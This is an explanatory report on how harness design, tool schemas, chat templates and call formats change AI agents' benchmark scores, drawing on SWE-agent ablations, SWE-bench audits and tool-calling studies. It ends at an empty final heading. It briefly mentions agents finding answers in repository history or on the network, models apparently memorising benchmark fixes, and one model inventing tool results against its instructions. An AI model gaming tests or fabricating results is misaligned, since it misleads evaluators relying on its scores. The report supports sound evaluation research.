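# Tool Schemas and Agent-Computer Interfaces as Hidden Variables in AI Evaluations

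## What a language model sees when it uses tools

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and produces more of them. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or look anything up. A language-model agent is a model joined to a program that can do these things. The program describes tools to the model, scans the model's output for a request to use one, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input so that the model can choose its next step. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model submits an answer or the program stops it.

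The program around the model is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in the agent except the model. Many papers call it a scaffold. The research harness mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, the command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code comes with 43 tools. The "SWE-bench harness", despite its name, is a test program that runs a finished agent on a set of tasks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the part of the harness that the model interacts with, meaning the commands it can give and the format of the computer's responses.

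### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in the way a program parses dates, and its harness offers a tool called `read_file`. The developer of the harness declares the tool, normally in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Read a text file from the repository.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
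    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Path relative to the repository root"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

This declaration is the tool schema, and unless the instructions add something, it is all the model learns about the tool before using it. According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, a developer can also supply a Python function, and the library builds the schema from the function's name, arguments, types and descriptive comment, ignoring the code inside. If `read_file` returns only the first 200 lines of any file and the description omits this, the model cannot learn of this limit from the schema.

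The schema then has to become tokens. A chat template, which is code that comes with the model, merges the instructions, the user's request, the schemas and the history so far into one sequence, with control tokens marking where each part begins. Models differ in the markers they expect. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two models fine-tuned from the same base model that need different markers; either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. A separate Hugging Face page, *Chat Templates*, calls the wrong format "a silent error" because the program raises no exception and the model performs badly. The model receives the finished sequence with no indication of whether a different template would have suited it better.

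With a commercial model, this step usually happens on the provider's servers. In native function calling, the harness sends the schema as data, and the provider places it in the model's input and parses the calls that come back. The person running the evaluation therefore cannot see how the schema is presented to the model either. To replace JSON with more compact notations in *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) had to do without native function calling, because the providers' interfaces convert the schemas internally.

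The model then writes its request, the tool call. For the example it might produce `{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "src/dates.py"}}`, with a marker on each side to separate it from ordinary text. The syntax depends on the model. In the example in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, Gemma 4 writes the word "call", a colon, the tool's name and then the arguments in braces. As the model writes, the software that serves it can also use constrained decoding, which rules out every next token that would break the required format. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the open-source serving project vLLM, describes such a set-up for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Constrained decoding leaves no trace in the context, so the model gets no indication of whether it is on, but it changes how many malformed calls an evaluation encounters.

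The model still outputs only text. As Hugging Face puts it, "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." A parser has to find the call and extract the tool's name and arguments, and the developer has to decide what happens when parsing fails, for example because the model left out a closing brace. The harness might drop the call, repair it or return an error. SWE-agent, the harness that Yang and colleagues built, returns an error message and asks again until it gets a valid reply. It then removes all but the first of those error messages from the history, so the model continues from a tidier record than the one it produced.

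Once the call is parsed, the harness runs the code behind `read_file`, usually inside a container, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the repository. Evaluators also choose what the container holds. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that the developers of a scientific model altered a benchmark's official container image so that agents could not find the correct solution in the repository's change history. An agent working in the altered container sees no sign that the official one included the solution.

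If `src/dates.py` has 3,000 lines, the harness may return all of them, the first few hundred, or a window with line numbers. Whatever text it returns is the observation. If the harness cuts the file at line 200 without a note, the file appears to the model to end there. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time and displays the number of lines above and below. When a command prints nothing, SWE-agent returns a message that the command succeeded without output.

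The harness appends the observation to the context, applies the template to the longer history, and starts the next turn. The model keeps no memory between turns, so it sees only what the harness sends each time, which may not be the full history. For example, SWE-agent shortens each observation older than the last five to a single line. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations. A saved trajectory can therefore contain text the model could no longer see when it made a particular decision, which matters when reading one to find out why an agent failed.

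### Why a success rate is a joint result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the dependence in a short formula. Let $s_t$ be the full state of the run at step $t$. The model never has access to $s_t$. It has access to $c(s_t)$, where $c$ is the function by which the harness builds the context, and it draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on that context:

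$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model. Changing $c$ can change the distribution of actions even when $\pi$ stays the same. The harness also computes the next state from the old state, the action and the observation, so a difference at the third step can still affect the thirtieth.

A success rate depends on the tasks and limits as well as the model and interface. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gave every model at most 50 turns. Yang and colleagues allowed four dollars per task, after which the harness submitted whatever edits existed. An interface that wastes turns lowers the success rate more under a tight limit than under a generous one, and an expensive model reaches a dollar limit sooner.

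A hidden variable here is an unreported factor that affects the score and may differ between two runs being compared. Readers can take a factor into account if evaluators report it. A factor that is the same in both runs cannot explain the difference between their scores, though it may have raised or lowered both.

The debugging story in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large and how quiet such a variable can be. An engineer ran Moonshot AI's own tool-calling test, about 4,000 requests, on the published Kimi K2 model served through vLLM. Moonshot's commercial service had produced 1,286 tool calls on this test, all of them valid. The engineer got 218. He or she traced the gap to three faults:

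- vLLM did not pass on a setting that makes the template add the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model tended to carry on the conversation as plain text where it should have called a tool.
- vLLM turned empty messages into a data structure that the template did not expect, and the template printed that structure into the prompt.
- The parser accepted call identifiers in one exact form and threw away otherwise valid calls that used another.

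After Moonshot's engineers repaired the template, the number of valid calls rose to roughly a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007) without any retraining of the model. The test counts well-formed calls, not finished tasks, so it doesn't measure how much a benchmark score would have changed, but an agent whose calls mostly fail will finish few tasks. Apparently in response, Moonshot released a checking tool with a later model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents the tool as a way for users of open models to verify that their installation runs them correctly.

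Most cases are less dramatic, and many are only partly disclosed. Deng and colleagues ran all their models through SWE-agent with the same prompt. They used the models' tool-calling support where they could, and for open-weight models they parsed calls out of the text. They mention this in their description of the set-up, but their ranking shows only the harness, not how calls were made. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6% and the open-weight Kimi K2 at 27.7%. The difference in model quality may well account for nearly all of that gap, but readers can't confirm this from the ranking alone, which is the part that other people copy.

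These effects matter most when a score is used as evidence that a system can or cannot do something. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the company uses benchmark results in deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI was discussing faulty tasks, but a faulty interface can mislead in the same way. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task with that harness, but a failure shows only that this combination of model and harness failed within the test's limits. Someone who had tested Kimi K2 on the unrepaired installation would have concluded that it could barely use tools, while anyone with a working template would have had a far more capable agent. When the capability is dangerous, underestimating it like this is the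 more serious error. Overestimation is less serious but probably common, as when a developer reports a score from a harness tuned to its own model and a customer with a plainer harness gets worse results.

In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless evaluators disclose the harness. The need for disclosure follows from how the loop works. They also claim that harnesses often matter more than models, which needs its own evidence.

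### SWE-bench and its known faults

Much of the evidence about interfaces comes from one family of coding benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks, selected from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each selected pull request resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. It solves the task if the patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that check existing behaviour.

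The average repository in the set has 438,000 lines, so something must select what the model reads. In the original experiments, a search program picked files and pasted them into the prompt. Even without tools, the amount of text affected how many tasks the model solved. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks (about 45) with up to 13,000 tokens of retrieved context and 1.22% (about 28) with up to 50,000, even though the larger selection included more of the files that needed editing. These counts are small, but the model and the tasks were the same in both conditions.

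Three other sets share the SWE-bench name. Lite contains 300 of the original tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes, and is small enough for experiments with many variants. For Verified, created in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Pro is a new, harder collection by Deng and colleagues at Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 are public, 858 are in reserve and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. On average, a reference solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files in the original set.

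Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tasks or harnesses. The research organisation Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from that January and March come from different harnesses.

Some SWE-bench Verified tasks are themselves faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The audit covered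 the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, but it implies that at least 16% of the 500 tasks are defective. For some tasks, the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task, which suggests that their training data included those tasks.

OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its automated review had flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers had flagged 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the same tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If nearly a third of the tasks are broken, models with an 80% pass rate must be passing some of the broken ones. In some cases this happens because the tests check too little and let incomplete fixes through.

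These faults matter less when comparing two interfaces on the same model and tasks. A test that rejects correct fixes will usually reject them under both interfaces, and a model that has memorized a fix depends little on its file viewer. Both effects probably make interfaces look more alike than they are. The scores are still poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

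## Listing the parts of the interface, with the SWE-agent experiment as the example

To measure how much a score depends on the interface, an evaluator first needs to list everything between the model and the environment. SWE-agent is a good example because Yang and colleagues built it to study interfaces. They published its commands and prompts, changed its parts one at a time, and counted how many tasks the agent solved after each change.

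### What SWE-agent puts in front of the model

SWE-agent is built on an ordinary Linux shell. The model can type any shell command, and it also gets ten special commands for jobs that models of the time did badly in a shell.

Three of these commands are for searching. `find_file` looks for file names, `search_file` looks for a string in one file, and `search_dir` looks for a string in a directory and lists the files that contain it, with the number of matches in each. If any of the three finds more than 50 results, it returns none of them and suggests that the model write a more specific query. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra query can be expensive.

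For reading, `open` displays a file with line numbers in the 100-line window, and `goto`, `scroll_down` and `scroll_up` move the window. The harness stores the position, so the model doesn't have to work out the next range of lines, as it would with a shell command such as `sed`. The paper prints the documentation that the model received for each command, in which `scroll_down` moves the window up 100 lines and `scroll_up` moves it down. The two descriptions are apparently swapped. It is unclear whether the mistake was in the prompt or only in the paper, but nobody could detect such a mistake from a success rate.

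The model changes a file by giving `edit` a range of line numbers and the replacement text. The viewer then displays the changed passage. A guardrail rejects edits that introduce a syntax error. `create` makes a new file, and `submit` ends the run and turns all the edits into a patch.

The rest of the interface is the text around these commands and the rule that shortens observations older than the last five. The prompt describes the commands and the reply format, includes the issue, and gives advice on strategy. It normally includes a demonstration, which is the full trajectory of a successful run.

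Yang and colleagues state four design principles:

1. Actions should be simple, with few options and short documentation.
2. Actions should be compact, so that an important operation such as an edit takes as few steps as possible.
3. Feedback should tell the model what its action did, without unnecessary detail.
4. Guardrails should keep errors from spreading and help the agent recover quickly.

Yang and colleagues designed the interface by reading runs on a few hand-picked development tasks. They then tried several combinations of the numerical settings on 37 other development tasks, with five samples each. GPT-4 Turbo did best with a 100-line window and the last five observations, solving 15.1% of tasks, compared with 10.8% with a 200-line window and the same history. For Claude 3 Opus, three combinations tied at 8.1%, including one with a 200-line window and the full history. Thirty-seven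 tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but Yang and colleagues used the 100-line window and last five observations for both models, though that combination was a clear winner only for GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the agent lost when a part changed

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Yang and colleagues ran their ablations with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent with the full interface solved 54 of them. The other task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

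| Part | Variant | Solved | Tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Full interface | 18.0% | 54 | |
| Editing | No edit command | 10.3% | 31 | −7.7 |
| Editing | Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| File viewer | 30-line window | 14.3% | 43 | −3.7 |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% | 38 | −5.3 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | 47 | −2.3 |
| Search | One result at a time | 12.0% | 36 | −6.0 |
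| Context | Full history | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| Prompt | No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 | −1.7 |

Every change lowered the number of tasks the agent solved, though the smallest drops were five to nine tasks and chance may explain some of them. Removing the edit command hurt most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method displays the result.

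At 10.3%, the agent without the edit command did no better than an agent with a plain shell and a demonstration, which solved 11.0%. The search commands, the viewer and the shortened history apparently did not help once the agent had no good way to edit. The parts depend on one another because the edit command takes line numbers, which the viewer supplies. This is also why the drops in the last column shouldn't be added together. The drops for no edit command, no search commands, whole files and full history total 18.3 points, which is more than the agent scored with the full interface.

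In the search rows, agents did worse with the one-by-one search than with no search tool, even though they were free to ignore it. The one-by-one version copied the search in editors such as Vim and VSCode. It opened the first match in the file viewer, with the surrounding lines, and the model moved through the rest with `next` and `prev`. A person would look at a few matches and then refine the search, but the agents tended to call `next` until they had seen every match. Each match took a turn and added another block of code to the context, so a common search term could exhaust the budget or the context window. Successful runs on the full benchmark took a median of 12 steps, so an agent that paged through thirty matches used more than twice that many on one query. Agents without search commands used shell tools such as `grep`, which can print a lot of clutter but do it in one turn.

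Yang and colleagues based this account on the agents' behaviour and did not test it, for example by raising the budget. If they are right, the penalty depends on the four-dollar limit as well as the tool, and a model that stopped paging sooner would lose less.

### How large was the gain over a plain shell?

In the paper's introduction, Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks than an agent with only the Linux shell (18.0% versus 7.33%). However, SWE-agent had a demonstration and that shell agent did not. With a demonstration, the shell agent solved 11.0%, which reduces the gap to 7 points. Yang and colleagues use this fairer baseline later in the paper, where they report a relative gain of 64%.

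Without the demonstration, SWE-agent solves 16.3% of the tasks and the shell agent solves 7.33%, a gap of 9 points. The demonstration added 3.7 points to the shell agent's score and 1.7 to SWE-agent's. It may have helped the shell agent more because a worked example partly makes up for awkward commands, though the difference is only a few tasks. The interface therefore added 7 points with the demonstration and 9 without it. The larger published figure also includes the effect of the demonstration.

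The models behind these results are now old. GPT-4 Turbo dates from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from February 2024. The ablation covers only GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the same tasks with SWE-agent, but Yang and colleagues published no shell-only result for it, so it is unclear how much the interface helped.

### mini-SWE-agent, the same group's later harness

According to *Mini SWE Agent*, the mini-SWE-agent project's page on the Python Package Index, SWE-agent's developers put a lot of emphasis on special tools in 2024, but a year later, with more capable models, a useful agent no longer needed much of this. mini-SWE-agent has only the shell, with no search commands, viewer or edit command.

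Even this harness involves several interface choices. It runs each command in a new process, so changing directory in one call has no effect on the next. It never shortens the history, so the saved trajectory, unlike SWE-agent's, is exactly what the model saw. The advertised 100 lines of Python cover only the central agent class and exclude the code that runs commands and contacts the model. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the agent at about 9,000 lines.

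The results have been good. The SWE-bench site lists a score of 65% on Verified in July 2025. In the official run of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came tenth with 70.0%. Vals AI, an independent testing company, also runs the benchmark with a harness whose only tool is the shell. Its highest score by September 2026 was 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. OpenAI's audit implied that at least 16% of the Verified tasks are defective, so a model that scores 97% must be passing many defective tasks. A likely reason is that it memorized the fixes.

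Version 2 of mini-SWE-agent also changed how the model issues commands. The 1.x releases search the model's text for a command, while the 2.x releases use tool calling. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two are "not necessarily comparable". EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own port of the agent, supports both methods. By default it uses function calling with a single `bash` tool, and for models that lack function calling it uses one marked block of text per turn.

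The team also changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, in the same move from 1.x to 2.x. Through 1.x the harness set it to zero wherever the model allowed that, and from 2.x the harness leaves it unset. If a model scores differently under the two versions, nobody can tell from the scores which change was responsible. A table that lists the harness as "mini-SWE-agent" without a version number omits both changes.

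### Do stronger models need less interface?

The success of mini-SWE-agent shows that a strong model can do well with a shell alone. Whether it would do better with more is a separate question, which needs the same model in both kinds of harness. Three sets of results allow a rough comparison:

- Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, an aggregator's copy of a table from February 2026, lists models under mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent.
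- The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus 2, a harness that offers only a terminal, with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness.
- The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has entries for Terminus 2 beside entries for Codex CLI and Claude Code.

| Model | Tasks | Shell only | Richer harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
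| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 68.4% | 76.0% | 7.6 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.4% | 74.8% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.4% | 74.2% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.8% | 73.2% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-bench Verified | 71.1% | 70.6% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
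| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2% | 83.4% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 2.7 |

The GPT-5.4 family fits the claim well, since its smaller models lose more with a bare terminal. The Center for AI Safety puts the gap for the older GPT-5 at 25 points. The Verified rows fit the claim less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses 7.6 points without SWE-agent's tools, while Qwen3-Coder-Next, which scores lower with those tools, loses nothing without them.

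Training may explain part of this pattern. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers may have trained a model under particular conventions for tool use, so that a harness suits it well or badly before it starts reasoning about the task. OpenAI makes both the GPT models and Codex CLI, so its smaller models may do badly in Terminus 2 because the harness is unfamiliar rather than because they need richer tools. The two harnesses also differ in more than their commands, so the gap measures the combined effect of all their differences.

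The harness also matters for strong models. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code, the model developer's own product, to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. Terminus 2 scored 62.9%. Different organisations submitted these entries, and some may have tuned their harness to the benchmark or let the model reason for longer, so the 22-point gap does not isolate the effect of the interface.

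The evidence shows only that current models no longer need special commands for viewing and editing files to solve most SWE-bench tasks. SWE-bench Verified cannot show much more than that, because a model that scores 97% with a shell can gain at most three points from a better interface.

Evaluators have adopted the bare shell as a standard way to compare models. Epoch AI reports that every current result on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 long tasks, comes from mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI argues that such a harness puts the burden "squarely on the model". It gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions suit some models better than others. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4 nano by 13.1 points in Terminus 2 but by only 2.6 in Codex CLI, so someone choosing between them would draw opposite conclusions about whether the larger model is worth its price, depending on the harness.

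Results that name the same harness may also come from different conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68.4% with mini-SWE-agent in Wizwand's table and 72.8% in the official February run that Willison copied out. The official entry specifies high reasoning effort. That setting or the harness version may explain the difference.

### The inventory

SWE-agent's configuration file sorts the interface into four groups: prompt templates, the code and documentation of the commands, control flow (how the harness parses replies and processes the history), and starting values for variables such as the window size. These groups are a reasonable starting point, but they leave out the spending limit and the model's own settings. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions. The agents had between zero and 37 tools and, as a group, used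 seven different strategies for shortening the context. Yet every agent that let the model act on its own could read, search, edit and run code. A list of capabilities would therefore make these harnesses look much alike, so an inventory has to describe the form each capability takes.

The list for a bare shell is almost as long. The entries for searching, reading and editing are all "whatever the shell offers", but the entry for the environment needs more care, because a model with unrestricted shell access can look for answers on the network or in the repository's change history. The Center for AI Safety discusses both exploits for mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2.

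The most reliable way to fill in the table is to log one complete request to the model from the middle of a run and compare it with the source code. If a provider converts the schema on its own servers, the evaluator should mark that step as unknown.

| Part | What to write down | SWE-agent in the 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Full text of every prompt, including advice on strategy | Description of the commands, issue text, strategy tips |
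| Demonstrations | Whether the prompt contains worked examples, and which | One successful trajectory |
| Tools | Name, description and arguments of each, exactly as sent | Ten special commands and the Linux shell |
| Call format | How the model writes a call, what the parser accepts, what follows a failure | A thought and a command; an error message and another try |
| Search | Form of the results, their limit, what happens above it | A summary of up to 50 results; above that, none |
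| Reading | Amount shown at once, line numbers, notes on omitted text | 100 numbered lines, with counts of the lines above and below |
| Editing | How the model marks the text to change, checks, what it sees afterwards | Line range, syntax check, view of the changed passage |
| Other feedback | Messages for errors, time-outs and empty output | A fixed message when a command prints nothing |
| State | What carries over from one call to the next | The open file and the position of the window |
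| History | What the harness keeps, shortens or rewrites, and when | Last five observations in full, older ones as one line |
| Limits | Turns, tokens, time and money, and what happens when they run out | Four dollars per task, then automatic submission |
| Model settings | Exact model version, temperature, reasoning effort | `gpt-4-1106-preview`, temperature zero |
| Environment | Container image, network access, change history | A Docker container holding the repository |
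| Submission | How the model ends the run, and what counts as its answer | `submit`, which turns all edits into a patch |

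## Choosing the format in which the model calls a tool

The call format is the notation a model uses to call a tool. mini-SWE-agent changed its call format when it moved from parsing commands out of text to tool calling. A harness can usually offer the same tools in several formats, so an evaluator could change only the format. But most studies of call formats also changed something else, which is one reason their results conflict.

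### One request in four formats

Take the earlier request to read `src/dates.py`. In native function calling, the harness sends the schema in a separate field and gets the call back as data:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "src/dates.py"}}
```

The provider parses the call, or the serving software does if the model is open. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by a developer in the forum thread *What is the exact system prompt that gets inserted*, the service builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and parses the output with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Anthropic may have changed this since. If the parser fails, the harness may receive an error or an ordinary message with no call in it.

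The harness can also paste the schema into the prompt, explain a notation there, and find the calls in the model's text itself. The notation is usually JSON or XML:

```text
[{"name": "read_file", "parameters": {"path": "src/dates.py"}}]

<read_file><path>src/dates.py</path></read_file>
```

Here the harness developer writes the parser and decides whether it repairs a malformed call or returns an error, which uses up one of the model's turns.

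A model that can program can call tools from code, with each tool presented as a function:

```python
from tools import read_file
print(read_file(path="src/dates.py"))
```

The Python interpreter parses the calls. One script can hold many calls, along with loops and calculations, but a single syntax error prevents the whole script from running.

In plain-language selection, the prompt describes the tools in ordinary prose and the model answers YES or NO for each:

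```text
Thinking: The issue concerns dates, so the parser's source is relevant.
Read the date parser - YES
Run the tests - NO
Assessment finished.
```

A simple pattern finds the YES answers. If the model words a line differently, the pattern misses it, and the harness may treat the answer as a NO or an error. This version also has no room for arguments, so the developer has to hard-code the path in the tool.

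Constrained decoding, which excludes tokens that would break the format, can enforce valid syntax wherever the format has a formal grammar. It prevents errors such as a missing brace or a number where the schema requires text, but not a call to the wrong tool or a request for `src/date.py` when no such file exists. For code, a grammar prevents syntax errors but not runtime errors. With native calling, the provider decides whether to constrain decoding or offer the constraint as a setting. With the other formats, the evaluator needs control of the serving software or a provider that accepts a grammar. None of the experiments below compares agents with and without the constraint, so its effect on success rates remains an open question.

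### Native calls against calls parsed from text

*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 tasks with 552 real tools, such as map services and file operations. The agent reaches the tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. In Oracle mode, the model gets only the tools the task requires. In Standard mode, it gets more than 220 tools, whose definitions take up about 44,000 tokens.

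Some providers limit the number of tools in a native request, for example to 128 for GPT-4o. To get around the limit, Lei and colleagues pasted the tool definitions into the prompt and had the model reply with a JSON list of calls. They then ran models both ways to measure any loss in performance. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Oracle, native | Oracle, pasted | Standard, native | Standard, pasted |
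|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.28 | 35.55 | 62.36 | 15.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.64 | 55.05 | 52.13 | 41.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.80 | 45.79 | 32.23 | 24.92 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.82 | 49.66 | 53.18 | 37.99 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.12 | 45.49 | 37.74 | 26.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.65 | 28.86 | 18.88 | 20.67 |
| GPT-5 | 68.06 | 68.28 | | |
| Kimi K2 | 59.41 | 60.57 | | |
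| GLM-4.5 | 55.00 | 52.68 | | |
| GPT-4o | 42.13 | 42.43 | | |

Claude Sonnet 4 lost 27 points in Oracle mode and 47 in Standard mode. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their prompt and the template Claude saw in training. They put its hallucination rate above 70%, because it often made up tool results even though the prompt forbade it.

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Kimi K2 also have native formats, but their scores barely changed in Oracle mode, so an unfamiliar template is not enough on its own to cause such a loss. Either Claude Sonnet 4 was unusually dependent on its own template, or something else in the set-up lowered its score. One possible cause is how the turn ends. In native calling, the model's turn normally ends after its calls. With calls in plain text, the harness may have to enforce this by stopping generation as soon as the model begins to write a tool result. Otherwise,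 a model that keeps writing will invent a result and reason from it. Lei and colleagues describe no such rule, and a rerun with one would show how much of the loss its absence explains. Their prompt also told the model to write only the list of calls, so it could not plan in visible text. That alone cannot explain the loss, because GPT-4o received the same instruction and its score barely changed.

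In Standard mode, five of the six models did worse with pasted definitions, though four of those five had been within five points of their native score in Oracle mode. Most models apparently handled the pasted format well with a few tools but not with hundreds. The order of the prompt may contribute, because the format instructions come before the 44,000 tokens of definitions. The sixth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did not do worse, but it solved less than a quarter of the tasks either way, so its score had less room to fall.

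This matters for the benchmark's main ranking, where an asterisk marks scores from pasted definitions. GPT-5 ranks first in Oracle mode with 68.1% but tenth of twelve in Standard mode with 23.4%. Another experiment by Lei and colleagues suggests that the format caused much of this drop. They used a search step to select five tool servers for each task, apparently few enough for native calls. GPT-5 scored 45.0%, about 22 points above its Standard score in the main ranking, while three other models scored 12 to 22 points below theirs.

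OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. GPT-4.1's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified was 2% higher with tools in the API's tools field than with schemas pasted into the prompt. If that means percentage points, the difference is ten of the 500 tasks, which could be chance in a single run. OpenAI recommends using only the field, partly to keep the model "in distribution", meaning on input that resembles its training data. Coding agents usually have far fewer than 220 tools, so the small effect is consistent with most of the Oracle results.

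### Code against JSON

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared calling tools through native JSON with calling them through code, on five Claude and nine GPT models. It used 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The functions are stubs that only return the arguments they receive, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can use the calls to finish a job.

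Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower for code (77.0% against 78.6%) because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each lost 20 to 27 points. Despite a warning in the prompt, these three wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Without them, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

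GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most from switching from JSON to code, 10.6 points each. Their JSON scores were 72.2% and 73.5%, well below the 81.9% of the much older GPT-4o. Code raised them to 82.8% and 84.1%, roughly GPT-4o's JSON score.

Patel and colleagues also tested chains, in which each call needs the result of the one before. They report no advantage for code on short chains and a gap of 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more steps. Only ten of their 52 chains had 13 or more steps, so the gap is based on very few tasks. Across all 52 chains, six models did better with code, seven did worse, and one did equally well.

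They attribute the gap to the extra turn that JSON needs for each link in the chain. A script can complete the whole chain in one turn, so the comparison changes the number of turns as well as the notation. The stubs probably add another difference. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The stub returns the radius instead, so the model still has to calculate the circumference, 43.98. It can do this in Python when it writes code, but it has no calculator when it makes JSON calls. Part of code's advantage on long chains may come from this difference, and that part would disappear if the tools returned real results.

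Another test required many independent calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when up to 70 were required, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, its accuracy was still perfect at 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls with JSON, so the limit is not inherent to JSON. Patel and colleagues suspect that it comes from the way Anthropic's models write out parallel calls. A cap on reply length could also produce the sharp drop, since each extra JSON call adds about 85 tokens by their figures.

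Earlier estimates of the benefit also differ. Patel and colleagues cite *CodeAct* (2024), which found up to 20% higher success with code on tasks that need several tools. They also cite a 2026 study of coding agents by Hong Yang, Qi Yu and Travis Desell, in which allowing only code changed pass rates by less than three points. The change may have been small because a coding agent can already write programs in its shell.

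### Plain-language selection and its replication

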